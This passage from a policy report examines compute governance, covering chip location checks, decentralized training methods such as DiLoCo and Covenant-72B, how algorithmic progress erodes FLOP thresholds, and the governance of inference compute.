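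Location checks and remote control may not stay separate, because a location check cannot stop anyone from using a smuggled chip. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require every advanced processor to verify a licence before connecting. That would address smuggling with the kind of remote control that Nvidia opposes.

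Chinese regulators have suggested that Nvidia's location software might be a backdoor, which Nvidia denies. Security specialists say that location checks need not weaken a chip or expose a customer's data, according to TRT World. This may not persuade a government that already regards Nvidia as an unreliable supplier. Buyers elsewhere may care more about whether they can get chips. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, an executive at a hardware reseller with a base in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers to get approval. He also worried that the new US rules could end up "vilifying an entire region".

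How much surveillance a check involves depends on what it records. The location of an accelerator in a large data centre reveals little, since the building is hard to hide anyway. But a law that used the existing limit on processing performance would also cover gaming cards such as the RTX 5090, so a tracker could show where a private person lives. Records of what an accelerator computes could expose trade secrets. Fingerprints and confidential computing reduce what an inspector sees, but Ansari thinks perfect privacy and perfect verification are fundamentally in tension.

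Remote off-switches also raise a question of sovereignty, because most of the leading chip designers are in the United States, which could gain the power to shut down other countries' data centres. Petrie and colleagues suggest that all or most of a group of governments should have to approve a licence, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail. Supporters often compare it to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites with the consent of the states concerned but cannot switch off their reactors. A state that accepts the agency's inspectors might therefore still refuse to buy chips that foreign governments could disable.

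## Experiments and trends: training with fewer or scattered accelerators

Tracking chips and metering their use would achieve much less if developers no longer needed thousands of accelerators in one place. Researchers can already train a single model across distant sites. Better algorithms are also reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, and developers are doing more of their computing outside the main training run.

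### Why ordinary training keeps chips together

When several clusters train one model in the ordinary way, each holds a full copy of the model and calculates, from its own part of a batch of text, how every parameter should change to predict that text better. The clusters then average these changes so that every copy is updated identically. Each cluster therefore has to send and receive a number for every parameter with each batch.

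Home internet connections are far too slow to train a large model across machines that exchange data at every step. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), one exchange for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about eight days at 60 megabits a second. DeepSeek-V3 took about 235,000 steps to train, so the exchanges alone would take some 5,000 years.

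Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, described a way to make the exchanges rare. The name is short for "distributed low-communication", and the method works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the data.
2. Each site trains its copy for 500 steps without contacting the others.
3. Each site works out how far every parameter has moved since the start of the round, and sends out these changes.
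4. The system averages the changes, updates the shared model and sends it back to every site.

If a parameter starts at 1.00 and one site moves it to 1.10 and another to 1.20, plain averaging would set it to 1.15. DiLoCo also uses the direction the parameter moved in earlier rounds, which gave better models than averaging alone.

In the main test, eight sites trained a model with 150 million parameters. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, was 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of computing. When the sites exchanged their changes every 1,000 steps instead of every 50, perplexity rose by only 2.9%.

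The largest model in these tests had 400 million parameters. Epoch AI cites later results in which going from one site to eight was as bad as cutting the training compute by a third. If that pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster. Each site also needs enough accelerators to train a whole copy of the model, so DiLoCo replaces one large cluster with several smaller ones.

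### The largest scattered runs

In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 72 billion parameters over the internet. Anyone with suitable hardware could join, and at least 70 participants did so at some point. To reduce traffic, each participant sent only the 64 largest of every 4,096 changes, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This cut the data sent for every 4,096 changes from 131,072 bits to 896, a 146-fold reduction. Participants recorded what they had left out and added it to later rounds.

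The table compares this run with two earlier ones and with Grok 4, which xAI trained conventionally. The FLOP figures for the scattered runs assume the usual six operations per parameter per token.

| Run | Parameters | Training FLOP | Time spent computing | Grok 4 used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 82% | 8,300 times as much |
| Consilience (2025) | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | Not reported | 1,700 times as much |
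| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 94.5% | 1,050 times as much |

Covenant's 94.5% means that participants spent little time waiting for one another, but the batch size and the length of each round imply that their chips averaged only about 22% of peak speed. With its maximum of 20 participants contributing, the network performed about 8 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, training Grok 4 would have taken about 200 years.

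Home users could not have taken part, because each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200s, a data-centre chip that US officials normally refuse to license for China. The participants' connections were probably unusually fast too. Lidin and colleagues give a download speed of 500 megabits a second, but at that speed it would take ten minutes to download 19 sets of compressed changes, each about 2 gigabytes. The exchanges took 70 seconds on average, so the quoted speed may apply to each GPU separately.

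0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, disputes Covenant's record, saying it trained a 107-billion-parameter model in July 2025. Its announcement omits the amount of training text, so nobody can calculate the FLOP from it. The company also claims a 95% cost saving, but such claims are hard to assess because projects of this kind don't typically report their total computing and communication costs (*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, 2026).

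Gaming cards can contribute if the software divides the model itself, so that each card holds only a few layers. Pluralis, a company that develops this method, trained an 8-billion-parameter model in June 2026 on thousands of GPUs, some of them gaming cards, according to Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026). Training of this kind is harder to regulate because many people own gaming cards and no registry lists the owners.

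Large companies have their own reasons to scatter training. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions, using connections of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional methods over the same distance. In this newer version of DiLoCo, sites no longer wait for one another. A coordinator running on CPUs merges whatever changes have arrived.

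The main benefit for Google is reliability. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) simulated 1.2 million chips that each fail once a year on average, or one failure every 26 seconds across the system. With the chips split into eight independent groups, the system did useful work 88% of the available time, compared with 58% for a single system that could drop failed chips and continue. The real experiments used only thousands of chips and models of up to 9 billion parameters. The method can also combine chips of different generations, so accelerators sold before any tracking rule would stay useful for longer.

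### What scattered training changes for regulators

All these runs used accelerators, so export controls and chip registries would still apply to most of the hardware. Scattering the accelerators mainly weakens methods that rely on finding one large site or customer.

Kryś and colleagues distinguish companies that link their own data centres from communities that train over the internet. A company's sites would remain easy to find. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites, or more than 800 megawatts each, as much as some of the largest data centres of 2026. The company would be spreading out to get enough electricity rather than to hide. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* notes that even five gigawatts is hard to supply in one place.

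Smaller rented sites are a bigger problem. A Chinese company could stay within the limit on remote access by renting 700 H100s from each of ten separate operators, then use DiLoCo to train one model on all of them. At 40% of peak speed, and allowing for the loss that Epoch AI cites for eight sites, those 7,000 chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about nine weeks. Officials might well decide that sites exchanging changes to a model are "linked data centers", but each operator would know only about its own rental. A run the size of Grok 4's would still take the same chips more than eight years.

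Epoch AI estimates that the computing used in community training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both rates held, community runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that they can obtain enough chips to do so this decade. One guide it uses is Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far. At that project's peak speed, 100 days of work would come to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly what was used to train GPT-4 and twice the EU's threshold.

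A community run may also be visible to outsiders. Covenant's participants exchanged their changes through Cloudflare, a commercial storage provider, and coordinated through a public blockchain. A regulator could have watched the run and might have asked Cloudflare to cut it off. Organisers who wanted to hide a run would have to give up some of this convenience, and nobody has shown how well a large run would then work.

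### How better algorithms age a threshold

The computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls every year, though estimates of the rate differ widely:

- Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, put it at about threefold a year.
- Epoch AI's estimate of December 2025 is about sixfold, with wide uncertainty.
- A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute estimated 16-fold to 60-fold in the same month, for catching up with an ability that another model already has.

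Part of the difference comes from how ability is measured. Ho and colleagues looked at how well models predict text. Tests of skills such as mathematics and coding also reflect gains from better data and later stages of training, which may hardly improve text prediction.

The figures for catching up are higher because they compare the first model to reach a level with the model that later reached it using the least compute. The first developer is usually trying to make its model as capable as possible, not to save chips. Later developers can copy published methods or distil the first developer's model. The higher figures therefore better indicate how soon an ability spreads, while the lower ones better indicate how fast the underlying methods improve.

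The table shows how this affects a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in California's law. It starts with a model that needs exactly that much computing today and uses the $260 million rental cost from the earlier example. It assumes that rents and chip speeds stay the same.

| Years from now | FLOP needed at 3 times a year | Rent | FLOP needed at 6 times a year | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
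| 0 | 1 × 10²⁶ | $260 million | 1 × 10²⁶ | $260 million |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | $87 million | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | $43 million |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | $29 million | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | $7 million |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | $10 million | 4.6 × 10²³ | $1.2 million |

A run the size of Covenant's could produce an equally able model after three years at the sixfold rate, or after almost five at the threefold rate.

Updating the threshold does not fully solve this. To keep covering models of the same ability, a legislature would have to divide the threshold by three or six every year, and would soon be regulating community projects and universities. If it wanted to cover only the frontier, it would have to raise the threshold about fivefold a year. Ansari cites a proposal by Erben and colleagues to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically. That would exempt companies behind the frontier, but also models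 whose abilities had worried legislators a few years earlier.

Defenders of compute governance reply that better algorithms also help those with the most chips. If a new method makes every chip six times as productive, a company with 1,000 times its rival's computing power keeps the same relative lead. The leading company may also discover the method first and keep it secret. This supports Sastry and colleagues' view that regulators could keep control over frontier models while losing it over less capable ones.

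Covenant-72B scored about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in July 2023, and took a little over half as much computing to train. At the threefold annual rate, the computing required should have fallen about 19-fold between the two models. Lidin and colleagues note that the comparison is not controlled, and compressing the exchanges may have reduced quality somewhat. But the result suggests that a published method is not enough to reproduce the efficiency of a leading laboratory.

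Companies that publish their models' parameters are much closer to the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in late 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The Institute for Progress estimates a lag of six and a half months for Chinese models, many of which are open-weight. These companies trained on large clusters, so the short lag is not evidence that scattered chips are enough. But the lag does limit how long controls on frontier training can keep an ability out of circulation, because once a model with that ability is published, nobody needs to repeat the training.

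### From training to inference

Developers can also improve a model's answers by using more computing for each one. A reasoning model writes out long intermediate steps before answering, or tries a problem many times and picks the best result. An answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning needs about 20 times as much computing as one of 500 tokens.

Each token takes about three times as much computing in training as in use, so using a model takes more computing in total than training it did once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For DeepSeek-V3, that is about 44 trillion tokens. A service that gave 100 million answers a day would reach that total in 2.4 years with 500-token answers and in 44 days with 10,000-token answers.

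Reinforcement learning makes inference part of training, because the model learns from its own scored attempts at problems. INTELLECT-2, a 2025 project, used more than 800 machines, and those generating attempts did four times as much computing as those updating the model. The machines generating attempts could use a copy of the model that was a few updates old and send back only text, so they didn't need fast links. Part of a training run can therefore happen on scattered machines whose work looks like ordinary inference. California's law counts computing for reinforcement learning towards its threshold, but an inspector would have to find all of that computing.

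Ord (2025) concludes in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that rapid growth in inference after release would derail governance based on training thresholds. It would also reduce the need for huge single data centres and make stolen or published parameters less valuable, because using them well would take many chips. Ord is less certain about inference used during training, which might simply restore the old pattern of growth or might let laboratories improve their models repeatedly by training each one on the best output of the last.

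*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that the compute thresholds in the main existing regimes do not cover inference. It gives a hypothetical example in which a model achieves an ability with 10²⁴ training FLOP instead of the usual 10²⁶ by running longer on each answer. A developer could use this method to stay below any current threshold.

Ansari reviews 20 ways to govern inference. Some extend existing checks, for example by verifying the identity of customers who send requests to a model as well as those who rent clusters. Others would confirm that a company is running the model it claims to run, or monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misuse. Fifteen of the 20 build on technology that commercial providers already use.

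That figure overstates how ready they are for regulation, because it means only that the underlying technology exists, and it holds only if the company cooperates. Ansari rates none of the 20 as adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself. Users can split their requests among many accounts, and anyone who can retrain a model can remove its built-in safeguards. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on privacy far more than recording the size of a training run.

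Even if training thresholds fail, the number of chips available still limits how many AI agents can run at once. In the earlier example, one H100 served 12 conversations with a 30-billion-parameter model. At that rate, a million agents would need about 83,000 H100s, while a thief with a copy of the parameters and eight H100s could run about a hundred. The 83,000 chips could be spread across many modest sites in different countries, so a regulator would have to add up the chips at all of them. The count would also have to include chips such as Nvidia's H20, which is poor at training but generates words slightly faster than the H100.
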